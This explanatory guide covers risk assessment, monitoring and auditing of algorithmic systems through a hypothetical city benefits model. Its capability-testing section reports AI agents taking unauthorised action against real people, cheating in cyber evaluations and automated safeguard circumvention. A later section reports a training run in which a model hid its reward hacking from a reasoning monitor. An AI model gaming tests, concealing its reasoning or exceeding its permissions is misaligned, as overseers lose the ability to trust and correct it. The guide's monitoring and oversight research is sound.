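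### A published assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, completed with an earlier version of the questionnaire, covers a model for Employment Insurance, the federal unemployment benefit. About 300,000 claims a year must be recalculated because new information has come in. The model predicts whether each older claim would go up, go down or stay the same. The department closes the claims predicted to stay the same, and officers concentrate on the rest.

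The project scored 30 points, which put it at Level I. Eighteen of those points came from questions about data, including four each for using personal information, combining several sources and connecting to other IT systems. The department rated the effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment as "little to no impact", which added one point each. It also answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable and that the stakes were not very high. Those answers are surprising, given that the clients were unemployed people and their income was at stake.

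Some of the reasons the department gave are poor. To explain why the effect on people's rights would be small, it pasted in a paragraph about a benefit of the project, reducing the backlog, without addressing rights. Its answer on economic interests was more informative. The model correctly identifies claims with no change 90% of the time, and the worst case is that it marks a claim as unchanged when the person is owed more money. The department didn't estimate how many people this would affect, but with hundreds of thousands of claims, even a small error rate could mean thousands. Its safeguards were random manual checks and a full recalculation for anyone who enquires, but someone who doesn't know they are owed money has little reason to enquire.

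The department scored four risk points for connecting to other systems, but it also gained a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connections to any other. The two answers can hardly both be right. Outsiders can spot the contradiction only because Canada publishes the answers as well as the score, which is the best feature of the scheme.

### Trace how a hazard leads to harm

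Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) starts from a possible harm and works out the sequences of events that could lead to it. The aerospace industry took it up during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate how likely various chains of failures are to damage a reactor's core. For a chain of three events, the calculation is

P(harm) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

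In the benefits office, one such chain runs from a wrong flag to missed rent to eviction. The forecast is 38 wrong flags a month, or 456 a year. Suppose the assessors can say only that between one in 100 and one in ten wrong flags leads to missed rent, and that between one in 100 and one in ten of those cases ends in eviction. The model would then cause between 0.05 evictions a year (one every 22 years) and 4.6. That range is far too wide for the city to decide whether to launch. The city could narrow it much more by surveying applicants' savings or checking local eviction records than by testing the model again.

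*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses broad probability bands, often a factor of ten wide, for general-purpose AI systems because there is too little history to support exact probabilities. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, looking for hazards under each. They trace how each hazard could spread into wider harm, estimate likelihood and severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

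The method needs much more evidence than a questionnaire: test results, inspection of the model's internals, experience with comparable systems, and expert estimates where nothing better exists. It also fits AI less well than it fits power stations. Engineers can split a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but a neural network doesn't divide into such parts. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system may fail in ways that nobody has mapped. A sequence of events that no assessor thought of adds nothing to the total, so a low total may only mean that the assessors missed something. The researchers accept that no current method can guarantee safety. Still, anyone who disagrees with the result can see which estimate to dispute, which is much harder with a single score out of 169.

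### HUDERIA and the people affected

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced a method that relies more on judgement and consultation. The method, *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Organisations don't have to use it, and they may adopt only some of its four parts.

The first part is an analysis of context. The team describes the system, looks for conditions that make harm more likely, such as a history of discrimination in the sector, and maps the possible effects. For each effect, it considers probability and severity, which combines scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches and for how long) and reversibility. The team can then continue the assessment, skip the rest of it if the system is harmless, or abandon the system.

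Before going further, the team asks what HUDERIA calls "zero questions" about whether building the system is a good idea. One is whether existing processes would solve the problem better. If half the errors in benefit applications come from one confusing question on the form, the city should rewrite the question before it buys a model.

In the second part, the team engages with the people affected, particularly those at greatest risk and those with least influence over the design. Team members also consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. For example, few people who assess benefit systems have recently had to live on a benefit. In the third part, the team uses what it has heard to review the mapped harms in more detail. The fourth part is a plan for reducing those harms and giving people access to a remedy.

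HUDERIA distinguishes the number of people affected from a group's exposure, which is the proportion of its members who suffer the harm. A footnote gives the example of poorer people, who may be highly exposed to a model that allocates public benefits. Thirty-eight wrong flags a month is a small number for a city, but they could affect a large share of the applicants in one housing estate.

HUDERIA mostly needs testimony, legal analysis and knowledge of local conditions as evidence. HUDERIA has no fixed formula for combining the four variables, so teams may use numbers, a matrix or written rules. This flexibility lets a team take seriously a harm that a questionnaire would miss, but it also makes it easy for a team to reach the conclusion its managers want, and two HUDERIA assessments may be hard to compare. The city would do well to use HUDERIA's questions to find the hazards and calculate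 probabilities only for the few chains that could end in eviction or something as bad. A questionnaire like Canada's is more useful to a government that has to sort hundreds of projects quickly.

### What capability tests show about risk

Providers of frontier models cannot list every use in advance, so they and outside evaluators test for dangerous abilities instead. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security than an earlier simulation, and its designers had not planted a way in.

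GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median run as 15.4 hours and $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to last much longer as a test. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

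This is strong evidence of a hazard. Twelve successes in 12 runs are hard to attribute to luck. By the usual 95% calculation, the true success rate under those conditions is at least 78%. The low cost also matters, because an attacker could afford to try many times.

However, the test conditions favoured the model. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards meant to stop it helping with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real attacker using the public version would have to get past the safeguards, find a way into a particular company and avoid being caught. In PRA terms, the test supplies one probability in a longer chain, so it cannot give the chance that a given company will suffer a break-in next year.

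Testing a model without safeguards is still sensible because safeguards can fail. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique for getting around even the best-defended ones. A result with the safeguards off shows how much depends on them. To decide whether to release the model, a provider also needs evidence of how long skilled attackers take to defeat the safeguards, who will have access to a version without them, and how the model performs against defenders who respond.

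Results also vary with the test. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on challenges that use real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard and none in the top category, "Elite". Someone who saw only one set of results would think either that the model could break into almost anything, based on Zero Energy, or that companies had little to fear, based on the Elite challenges.

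A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. In its failed tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did not break in with the time, tools and computing power it had, but AISI has found elsewhere that raising limits on computing power changes what models can do. Evaluators also have to check successes by reading the records of a run to see how the model reached the goal, because in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

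The result still matters before anyone suffers an attack, because a company can improve its defences without knowing the exact probability of one. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the recent progress as changing the risk calculation for every organisation.

The tests can also cause harm. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. Anyone planning to test a capable agent should therefore assess the risks of the test before running it.

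## Detect warning signs while the system runs

The approval record from before launch lists the harms the city accepted and the conditions it attached. To monitor the system, the office turns each of these into something it can count. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the playbook for its risk framework, advises organisations to define acceptable limits for a system's performance and the corrections to make when it goes beyond them. The corrections are easy to neglect. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops that NIST ran with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Participants wanted thresholds that would trigger a review, but one said it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly.

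A usable rule therefore has a signal, a threshold, an owner who must act and a response that the owner cannot skip. For the benefits model, some of the rules might look like this:

| Risk named before launch | Signal | Threshold | Owner | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model flags correct applications | Flags in a month | Above 127 or below 69 | Head of benefits | Investigate 30 random flags within a week and pay undisputed amounts meanwhile |
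| A long delay leads to missed rent | Days a payment has been on hold | 21 | Casework manager | Release the payment and finish the investigation afterwards |
| One group gets most of the wrong flags | Wrong flags per 100 correct applications, by group | Twice the rate for everyone else over six months | Equality officer | Have a second caseworker review each flag in that group before payment stops |
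| A data feed fails | Applications with a missing field | 5% in a day | IT manager | Switch the model off and pay as normal |
| A manager lowers the flagging score | The setting recorded in the log | Any unauthorised change | Official who approved the launch | Restore the setting and review the approval |

Most of these thresholds are judgements that the city would have to defend. The responses protect applicants before anyone knows the cause, which may take weeks to find.

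NIST also advises organisations to write down the risks they will not measure, and why. One such risk here is that a wrongly investigated family never applies again. That family produces no flags, delays or complaints, so the city's dashboard looks the same as it would if the problem had been solved.

### How directly a signal indicates harm

Input drift is a change in the applications themselves, such as a larger share coming from people with irregular earnings after a local factory closes. It is often the earliest warning sign but the least direct evidence of harm, because the model may handle the new applicants well. Monitoring for input drift can also miss problems. If the city changes which expenses applicants may deduct, the right answers change, but the applications may look the same as last year's.

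A change in the outputs, such as more flags, is a more direct sign of harm because each flag delays a payment, but it does not show whether the flags are right. The city can measure errors by counting the closed investigations that found nothing wrong, since in each of those someone waited for no reason. It still has to ask those people how the delay affected them.

Human overrides are harder to interpret. If caseworkers start dismissing more flags, the model may have got worse, or they may be clearing a backlog. A fall in overrides could mean a better model or less attentive staff. No overrides at all would be a bad sign in this office. The forecast is that 38 of every 98 flags are wrong, so a second caseworker who agrees with all of them is almost certainly not checking them.

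People who complain can describe the harm, but the number of complaints is a poor measure of how common it is. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that people may not report a problem if reporting is a burden or they don't know they can. One workshop participant expected people to ignore automated surveys, or to answer them only if they were unhappy. The city shouldn't assume that a month with few complaints had few problems. It should also read every complaint, because a single letter may reveal a fault that monthly totals would not show, such as the model misreading one employer's payslips.

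In a near miss, something stops the harm just in time. For example, a caseworker might notice a wrong flag an hour before the payment run. Nobody loses anything, but the office learns that its safeguard depends on one person's alertness. Staff will report near misses only if doing so doesn't count against them.

### Measure drift in the applications

Banks face the same problem with credit models, which predict whether a customer will default within, say, 12 months. They can't check the prediction until the year is over, so in the meantime they check whether today's customers still resemble those the model learned from. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, examine along with several rivals. If q<sub>j</sub> is the share of people in group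 j when the model was built and P<sub>j</sub> is the share now, then

PSI = Σ (P<sub>j</sub> − q<sub>j</sub>) × ln(P<sub>j</sub> / q<sub>j</sub>),

where the sum runs over all the groups. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial one.

Suppose the share of applicants with irregular earnings doubles from 10% to 20%. The index is 0.10 × ln(2) − 0.10 × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.08, which counts as no substantial change under the rule of thumb. But in the hypothetical test results from before launch, the model wrongly flagged 10% of these applicants and 1.1% of everyone else. If those rates hold, wrong flags rise from 38 a month to about 55. The index misses this because it measures how much the population has changed and doesn't include the model's error rate for each group.

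The cut-offs also stay the same however many people the office counts and however many groups it sorts them into. With 50 applicants from one housing estate in ten equal groups, chance alone produces a PSI of around 0.2, which counts as a small change under the rule of thumb. If the city adds a new answer to its form, a group that used to be empty now has people in it, which makes the index infinite.

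Replacing the rule of thumb with a significance test doesn't solve the problem when samples are large. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100,000 customers, among whom the share of men goes from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test finds this change highly significant, although it is too small to matter to any bank. One alternative they review compares the largest relative change in any group with a limit that the user sets according to what is at stake. In the benefits example that change is 100%, which would exceed any sensible limit. The measure is too sensitive when there are many small groups, but a benefits office has good reason to look closely at changes in those groups.

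Measures of a shift in the data cannot be used to explain why it happened. Collecting data may even cause the shift. For example, if a new lender runs credit checks on a whole population for marketing, every customer gains an extra enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody's finances have changed.

### Set a control limit and respond to the alarm

A control limit is a line that a count should rarely cross by chance. Factories have long set it three standard deviations from the expected value. If each of n applications has a probability p of being flagged, the standard deviation of the monthly count is √(np(1 − p)). The city expects 98 flags from 2,000 applications, so p is 0.049 and the standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.049 × 0.951), or about 9.7. Three standard deviations are about 29, so the upper limit is 127 and the lower limit is 69.

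If the forecast is right, chance would push the count above 127 roughly once in 50 years. But the forecast is very uncertain because the supplier's test was small. The true number of wrong flags could be as high as 58 a month, in which case a normal month would have 118 flags and the alarm would go off in nearly one month out of five. The city should recalculate the limit after a few months of real use, but only once it has checked closed cases. Otherwise it may treat a fault that was there from the start as normal.

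Now suppose that the model raises 150 flags in one month. That is more than five standard deviations above the forecast, so something has almost certainly changed. The first thing to check is the number of applications, because 3,000 of them would produce about 147 flags with nothing wrong at all. If there were 2,000 as usual, at least two explanations fit:

| | Applications with errors | Right flags | Wrong flags | Total flags |
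|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 100 | 60 | 38 | 98 |
| More applicants make errors | 190 | 114 | 36 | 150 |
| The model wrongly flags 4.7% of correct applications, up from 2% | 100 | 60 | 90 | 150 |

The alarm is the same whether more applicants are making errors or the model has got worse. In the first case, the model is working as intended, although fraud or a badly worded question on the form could be causing the errors. In the second, 90 households are waiting for money because of the model's mistakes.

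The 30 random investigations in the city's rule can show whether errors have become more common or the model has deteriorated. They should find about 23 applications with errors in the first case and about 12 in the second. The sample has to be random because the investigations that close first are usually the easy ones.

A normal number of flags in a month doesn't prove that the model is accurate, because a model that caught only 38 errors and wrongly flagged 60 correct applications would also produce 98 flags.

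### What the monthly count misses

If investigations take six weeks, the city learns in mid-May whether the flags from the end of March were right. By then it has flagged about 140 more applications.

To find errors among the 1,902 applications a month that the model doesn't flag, the city has to check some of them itself. It could pay 50 a month as normal and then check them. If it found 13 errors in a year's 600 checks, the best estimate would be 41 missed errors a month, close to the forecast of 40. But the 95% range would run from about 22 to 70, so a year of checking would reveal only a large rise in missed errors. The checks would still be worth doing, because nothing else on the city's list measures missed errors.

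A rise in wrong flags is harder to detect in a small group. If a group submits 20 correct applications a month and 2% are wrongly flagged, the city would expect one wrong flag every two or three months, and two in the same month would happen by chance about once in 16 months. Even if the rate tripled, the group would get only one or two wrong flags in a typical month. The city can pool a year of data, but for a group this small it would learn more by having someone read every file.

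Slow changes can also stay below the monthly control limit. When the share of applicants with irregular earnings doubled, the expected number of flags rose from 98 to 115 a month, still under the limit of 127. At that rate, the alarm would take between eight and nine months to sound on average, and by then nearly 150 more households would have had their payments wrongly delayed. A second limit on the quarterly total helps detect such changes sooner. At the original rate, the expected total is 294 flags, and the upper limit is 344. A full quarter at the new rate would have about an even chance of exceeding that limit.

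The city can't add limits indefinitely, because each one brings more false alarms. If it watches 20 unrelated signals and investigates whenever one leaves its usual 95% range, it will have at least one false alarm in 64% of months. Staff soon learn to expect false alarms and are slower to investigate the next one. The office can watch for this alarm fatigue by tracking how long it takes to respond and make repairs, a measure NIST suggests. If responses slow as alarms increase, the city should widen some limits or drop the signals that have never led to action.

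### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

Suppose late payments lead to two evictions a year among the 1,176 households the model flags, and the city buys a tool to predict which households are in danger. The tool catches 90% of coming evictions and raises false alarms for 5% of the other households. In an average year, it would produce about two true alarms and 59 false ones, so 97% of its alarms would be false. A false-alarm rate of 1% would still produce about 12 false alarms a year.

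Whether this is acceptable depends on how the city responds to each alarm. If it responds with a phone call, and an emergency payment where needed, then preventing two evictions is well worth 61 calls a year. If each alarm shut down the model, the city would soon start ignoring the alarms. It makes sense to begin with a response that takes little effort to repeat for false alarms, and to save more disruptive ones for alarms that a person has confirmed.

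The city also can't practically check the 90% claim. With two evictions a year, it would need decades of cases to tell a tool that catches 90% from one that catches 70%. Detection rates for rare harms nearly always come from artificial tests, so the city should ask how closely the test cases resembled its own applicants.

### Monitor language models and agents

Suppose the city later uses an AI agent, a system built on a language model that can take actions as well as produce text, to request missing documents. The agent reads files, writes to applicants and can place a hold on a payment. Counting holds each month would catch some problems. But the agent may act differently each time it gets the same instruction, and it could cause harm that no monthly total would show, such as telling an applicant that a deadline has passed when it hasn't.

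The basic record of an agent's work is a trace, an ordered account of its instructions, the text it produced, the tools it used and what they returned. A trace can be hard to assemble because its parts may be stored in different places. The supplier may have the agent's text, the city may have its emails, and a separate payment system may have the record of the hold. Rao and colleagues list such fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. A shared case number and synchronised clocks would make the records much easier for a later investigator to combine.

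Rules can stop harmful actions that are easy to describe in advance. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) discusses AgentSpec, a system that builds its rules from a trigger, a condition and an enforcement action. In the benefits office, the trigger could be an attempt to hold a payment, the condition could be that no caseworker has approved it, and the enforcement action could be to block the hold and alert the caseworker's manager. A rule like this gives the same result every time, but it covers only what somebody thought to write down, and no simple rule will catch a misleading letter.

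A model-based monitor is a second language model that reads the trace and judges whether something has gone wrong. It can detect harms nobody listed, and it can read far more than a caseworker could. It can also be wrong, and it may score the same trace differently on another day.

A monitor's accuracy depends greatly on the information it receives. Zhou and colleagues built a safety system for small language models that answer questions from documents. The system decides whether to admit a request, how to handle it, whether the documents support an answer, and whether to release the answer. With all the stages connected, the release decision was right 96.0% of the time. When the researchers left the checking mechanisms in place but withheld the evidence from earlier stages, accuracy fell to 69.5%. If real requests resembled those in the test, an office that sends 10,000 answers a month would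 have 3,050 wrong decisions instead of 400. Removing the first check, on whether to admit a request, also substantially increased the number of answers the system wrongly released.

These results are for single questions and answers. A monitor has much more to follow when an agent works through a case over several days, so the city shouldn't assume it would get 96%. Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake with very different consequences. Blocking a harmless letter annoys a caseworker, but letting through a false deadline may cause a family to lose its benefit. Before buying, the city should ask for the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the number of harmful cases in the test.

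The first check shows how a developer may accept an increase in one error rate to reduce the other. The system immediately admits any request that matches a list of patterns known to be harmless. It checks all other requests with its rules and a detection model, either of which can reject a request. This reduces unnecessary blocking, but it also admits harmful requests that are worded like harmless ones.

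### When training spoils the signal

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. During training, a model may find a way to earn a high score without doing the task, such as altering a test so that faulty software passes. Developers call this reward hacking. Models have often described such plans in their reasoning, which makes it very useful to monitor as long as it reflects their actual plans.

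*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main figures.

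Even a perfect monitor that read only the reasoning, and not the solutions, could have caught at most 89% of the hacks at the beginning of the run and 64% at the end. Yet anyone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have reported a great success.

This was one small run that Google did not use for any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. The explanation is fairly secure, however, because in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. Google cites the result to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy is sensible, though it can't guarantee that the reasoning is honest. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model, and that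 nobody knew this at its release because the test for it didn't yet exist.

The benefits model has no written reasoning to corrupt, but retraining could make its warning signs unreliable too. If the supplier retrains it to reduce complaints, the model could learn to flag fewer correct applications, or to flag people who seldom complain, such as those who speak little of the local language. Complaints would fall either way, so a fall would not show that the model had improved. Managers can also distort a signal. For example, a head of benefits who gets a bonus for staying below 127 flags may delay some of March's flags until April. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this problem as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people use it as a target.

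Google could detect the silent hacks because it could also look for them in the solutions themselves. The city needs a similar second way to find problems, and its random checks of flagged and unflagged applications would provide one, as long as the supplier never trains on the results and nobody's pay depends on them.

### Keep logs that can serve as evidence

The law sets minimum logging duties, but a log can meet them and still be useless to a household that wants to know why its payment stopped. Zhou and colleagues record four things about each safety decision: which part of the system was responsible for it, the policy it applied, the evidence it consulted and the outcome. They record decisions to allow something as well as decisions to block it. Without records of what was allowed, an investigator could see every warning the system raised but not when it failed to raise one it should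 have.

For each application, the city would want to record:

- the time, the case number, the version of the model and the flagging score then in force
- the data the model received, before anyone corrected them
- the model's score, whether or not it led to a flag
- who saw the flag, what the screen showed them, what they decided and why
- when the payment stopped and when it resumed
- any alarm that was active at the time, and who had received it.

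An agent's log would also need its instructions, actions and permissions, and the output of every monitor. The log should include any reasons the agent gave, but given Google's result, an investigator should treat them as just another part of the agent's output.

Whoever runs the system shouldn't be able to edit the log. The easiest protection is to send a copy straight to the city's auditor.

A log this detailed is itself a hazard because it contains people's incomes, illnesses and family arrangements. Someone could steal it, or another department could search it for fraud suspects. Removing names doesn't solve the problem, because times and details of activity can be enough to identify a person. Monitoring also depends on sharing information, but Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that organisations can't legally share without consent. A city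 may therefore be unable to send its supplier the records that would explain a fault.

Some monitoring tools avoid this by reporting only totals and patterns. These are enough for a control limit, which requires only a count. But they don't help a family prove that the model flagged their application in March and that they lost their home in June. They also don't help with checking for discrimination, because that requires knowing applicants' ethnicity, which a cautious office avoids collecting.

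The city can ease the conflict by keeping more detail on some applications than on others. For the 98 or so applications flagged each month, it should keep the full record until the appeal period ends. For the rest, it can keep only the case number, model version, score and outcome, except in the random sample, which needs a full record. The city can store sensitive characteristics in a separate file that caseworkers can't see, and an analyst outside the benefits department can use that file to calculate rates by group. The log should also record everyone who opens it, so that the city can discover whether another department has been using it to look for suspects.

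## Investigate harm and audit the system afterwards

Suppose a family writes to the city in September. The model flagged their application in March, the payment came six weeks late, and in June they lost their home. Their letter warrants an incident investigation, which starts from one harm and looks for its causes. However thorough, an investigation of this case can't show how often the model flags correct applications. For that the city needs an outcome audit, which measures how a system affects everyone whose case it handles. A compliance audit checks whether the city and its supplier did what the law, their contract and the launch approval required.

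| Inquiry | Question in the benefits example | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Incident investigation | Why did this family's payment stop, and did that cost them their home? | The case file and full log, the model version that ran in March, the staff and the family |
| Compliance audit | Did the city and the supplier carry out their duties? | Assessments, contracts, alarm records, and staff who can show what they do in practice |
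| Outcome audit | How often does the model flag correct applications, and whose? | A random sample of all applications, the right answer for each, and data on applicants' groups |

A system can pass a compliance audit and still harm people. The city may have filed its impact assessment, kept its logs and told applicants about the model, yet be delaying payments to hundreds of families who made no mistake.

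### Decide who investigates and what they can see

Vadlamani and colleagues sort auditors by the access they usually have. An organisation's own team has white-box access, which includes the training data and the model's internal workings. A trusted outside firm usually has grey-box access, so it can read documents and run tests under controlled conditions. Regulators may have either kind. Academic researchers, campaign groups and users have black-box access, which only lets them submit inputs and look at the outputs.

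In the benefits office, the city has the case files and the supplier has the model. An outcome audit doesn't need the model's internals, because the city's records show whom the model flagged. An incident investigation usually has to rerun the model, so the contract should give the city's investigators, and any external auditor they appoint, the right to test old versions. Internal auditors already know the office and can start the same day. External auditors take longer, but they don't work for the managers whose decisions they may have to criticise.

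Audits by people with no inside access can still have a large effect. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three companies' software for classifying the gender of a face. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In a follow-up audit the next year, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had reduced their errors, most of all for darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had high error rates for that group. Publicity seems to have improved only the products covered by the first audit. This method wouldn't work on the benefits model, because outsiders can't submit test applications.

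### Preserve the evidence

The investigator's first job is to suspend all deletion, because the six-month minimum for keeping logs would run out in the month the family's letter arrives. The next is to copy the logs, the case file, the alarm records and the emails between caseworkers and the supplier to storage that neither the caseworkers nor the supplier can edit. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, helps prove later that nobody has altered the copies.

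The supplier must also preserve the model as it ran in March, including the flagging score and the software that prepared the data. Testing the current version could be misleading if an update has since removed the fault or added another. The city can pause the model at once to protect applicants, as long as nobody overwrites the old version.

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) warn in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that even mandatory reporting will leave gaps in the evidence, because logs may record too little and someone may corrupt or destroy them. Their paper draws on years of cataloguing publicly reported AI harms. The investigator should list what is missing and who was responsible for keeping it.

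### Establish what happened and find everyone affected

The investigator builds a timeline from the records before interviewing staff, whose memories may have changed since they learned about the eviction. Suppose the timeline shows that the town's largest employer redesigned its payslips in February. The model began to misclassify overtime pay as undeclared income, and it flagged the family's application on 3 March. Payment stopped that day and resumed on 14 April. The city's rules required staff to release any payment after 21 days on hold, but the casework manager was on leave and nobody else had the authority to do it. The investigator also needs to find out what staff did when the number of flags in March passed the alarm limit.

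It can be hard to say when an incident began or ended. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear when the faulty components entered the process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care. In the city's case, the late payment arrived in April, but the worst harm came two months later.

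The same fault has probably affected other people. The AI Incident Database uses the term "variant" for an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as a known one. The investigator would look for variants among everyone who submitted the new payslips, including people who never complained and people who gave up and withdrew their applications. A letter to the address on file may not reach a family that has been evicted, so the city should also ask advice centres and shelters to help find these families.

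### Test whether the system caused the harm

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) calls the events between an AI system's deployment and the harm a "chain of harm". She counts a case as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to what happened. An investigator can test the chain one step at a time.

The investigator's first and easiest step is to rerun the preserved model on the family's application, then correct the overtime entry and run it again. If the flag disappears, the misreading caused it. The log should show whether the flag stopped the payment or a caseworker had already decided to hold it for another reason.

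The investigator will find it harder to establish whether the delay led to the eviction. As Paeth and colleagues point out, that depends on whether the harm would have happened without the system, which nobody can observe. But the investigator can look at similar families whose money came on time. Applicants who scored just below the flagging score should closely resemble those just above it. Suppose that 12 of 100 wrongly flagged families just above the line fell behind with their rent, compared with four of 100 families with correct applications just below it. The delay would then account for about eight of the 12. With groups this small, the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from about one to 15 families in 100.

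The comparison also can't identify the eight families. To find out whether this family was one of them, the investigator needs the family's bank statements and the landlord's letters. If the family already owed three months' rent in February, the delay may only have brought the eviction forward.

Hoffmann's study of more than 200 incidents also helps separate causes that need different repairs. An AI failure is an error, malfunction or bias in the system. A failure of human oversight happens when people and the system fail as a team, and "integration harm" is an unintended result of using a system in a particular setting. The family's case arguably includes all three. The model misread a payslip, nobody released the payment after 21 days, and the city's process stopped the whole payment over a single flag. If the supplier corrects only the payslip error, another fault could do the same damage.

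### Sample unflagged applications as well as flagged ones

Searching for the new payslips will find the victims of one known fault. To learn how often the model wrongly flags people for any reason, the auditor takes a random sample of all applications and works out the right answer for each. About 5% of applications contain errors, so a sample of 421 should include about 400 without errors.

Suppose the sample contains 400 correct applications and the model flagged 20 of them. That is an error rate of 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%. The city receives 1,900 correct applications each month, so at that rate the model would wrongly flag about 95 of them. The interval gives a range of about 63 to 144.

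Checking only the flagged files could give badly misleading results, although it would be cheaper because caseworkers have already investigated them. For example, two neighbourhoods might each have had 40 flags last year, 20 of them wrong. The flagged files would suggest that the model treats both alike. But if one neighbourhood submitted 1,000 correct applications and the other only 200, the model wrongly flagged 2% of correct applications in the first and 10% in the second.

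The auditor also needs unflagged files to count the errors that the model missed. But a sample of 421 applications would include only about 21 with errors, so the auditor could estimate the share that the model catches only to within about 20 percentage points either way. For a better estimate, the auditor can take extra files from the applications most likely to contain errors, but must then weight the results so that each kind of application counts in proportion to how common it is.

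Reviewers shouldn't know which files the model flagged. A reviewer who spends two hours on a flagged file and ten minutes on an unflagged one will find more mistakes in the flagged file, even if the applicants were equally careful.

The auditor should also report any files that nobody could check. Suppose the sample included 15 more families who had moved and couldn't be traced. If the model had wrongly flagged all of them, the rate would be 35 in 415, or 8.4%. That is unlikely, but the auditor still shouldn't leave those files out without comment, because families who lost their homes are among the hardest to trace.

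### Report the findings and repair the harm

An investigation report has to state how certain each finding is. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, one method of classifying cases in the AI Incident Database, marks each cause as "known" or "potential" and records the supporting text and the analyst's reasons. The city could do the same, listing the payslip error as a known cause of the flag and the late payment as a potential cause of the eviction until the family's bank records confirm it or rule it out.

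The city first pays the harmed families what it owes them, considers compensation and removes any suspicion of fraud from their records, including copies held by other departments. It then needs to fix the process as well as the model, for example by making the payment system release money automatically after 21 days. The supplier should test the corrected model on both the preserved cases and new ones, because a model that has only learned to accept one employer's payslips may fail the next time payslips are redesigned. A second random sample a few months later would show whether the rate of wrong flags has fallen.

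### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can go wrong when audits are compulsory. It covers automated tools that employers use to screen people for jobs or promotion, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

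The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, and treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool chose the right people. In the benefits office, it would compare how often the model flags people in each group, but not how often those flags are wrong.

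Few audits have appeared. In an early search for *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues searched periodically for 18 months and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits. These audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, but more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report, and this software often includes automated screening.

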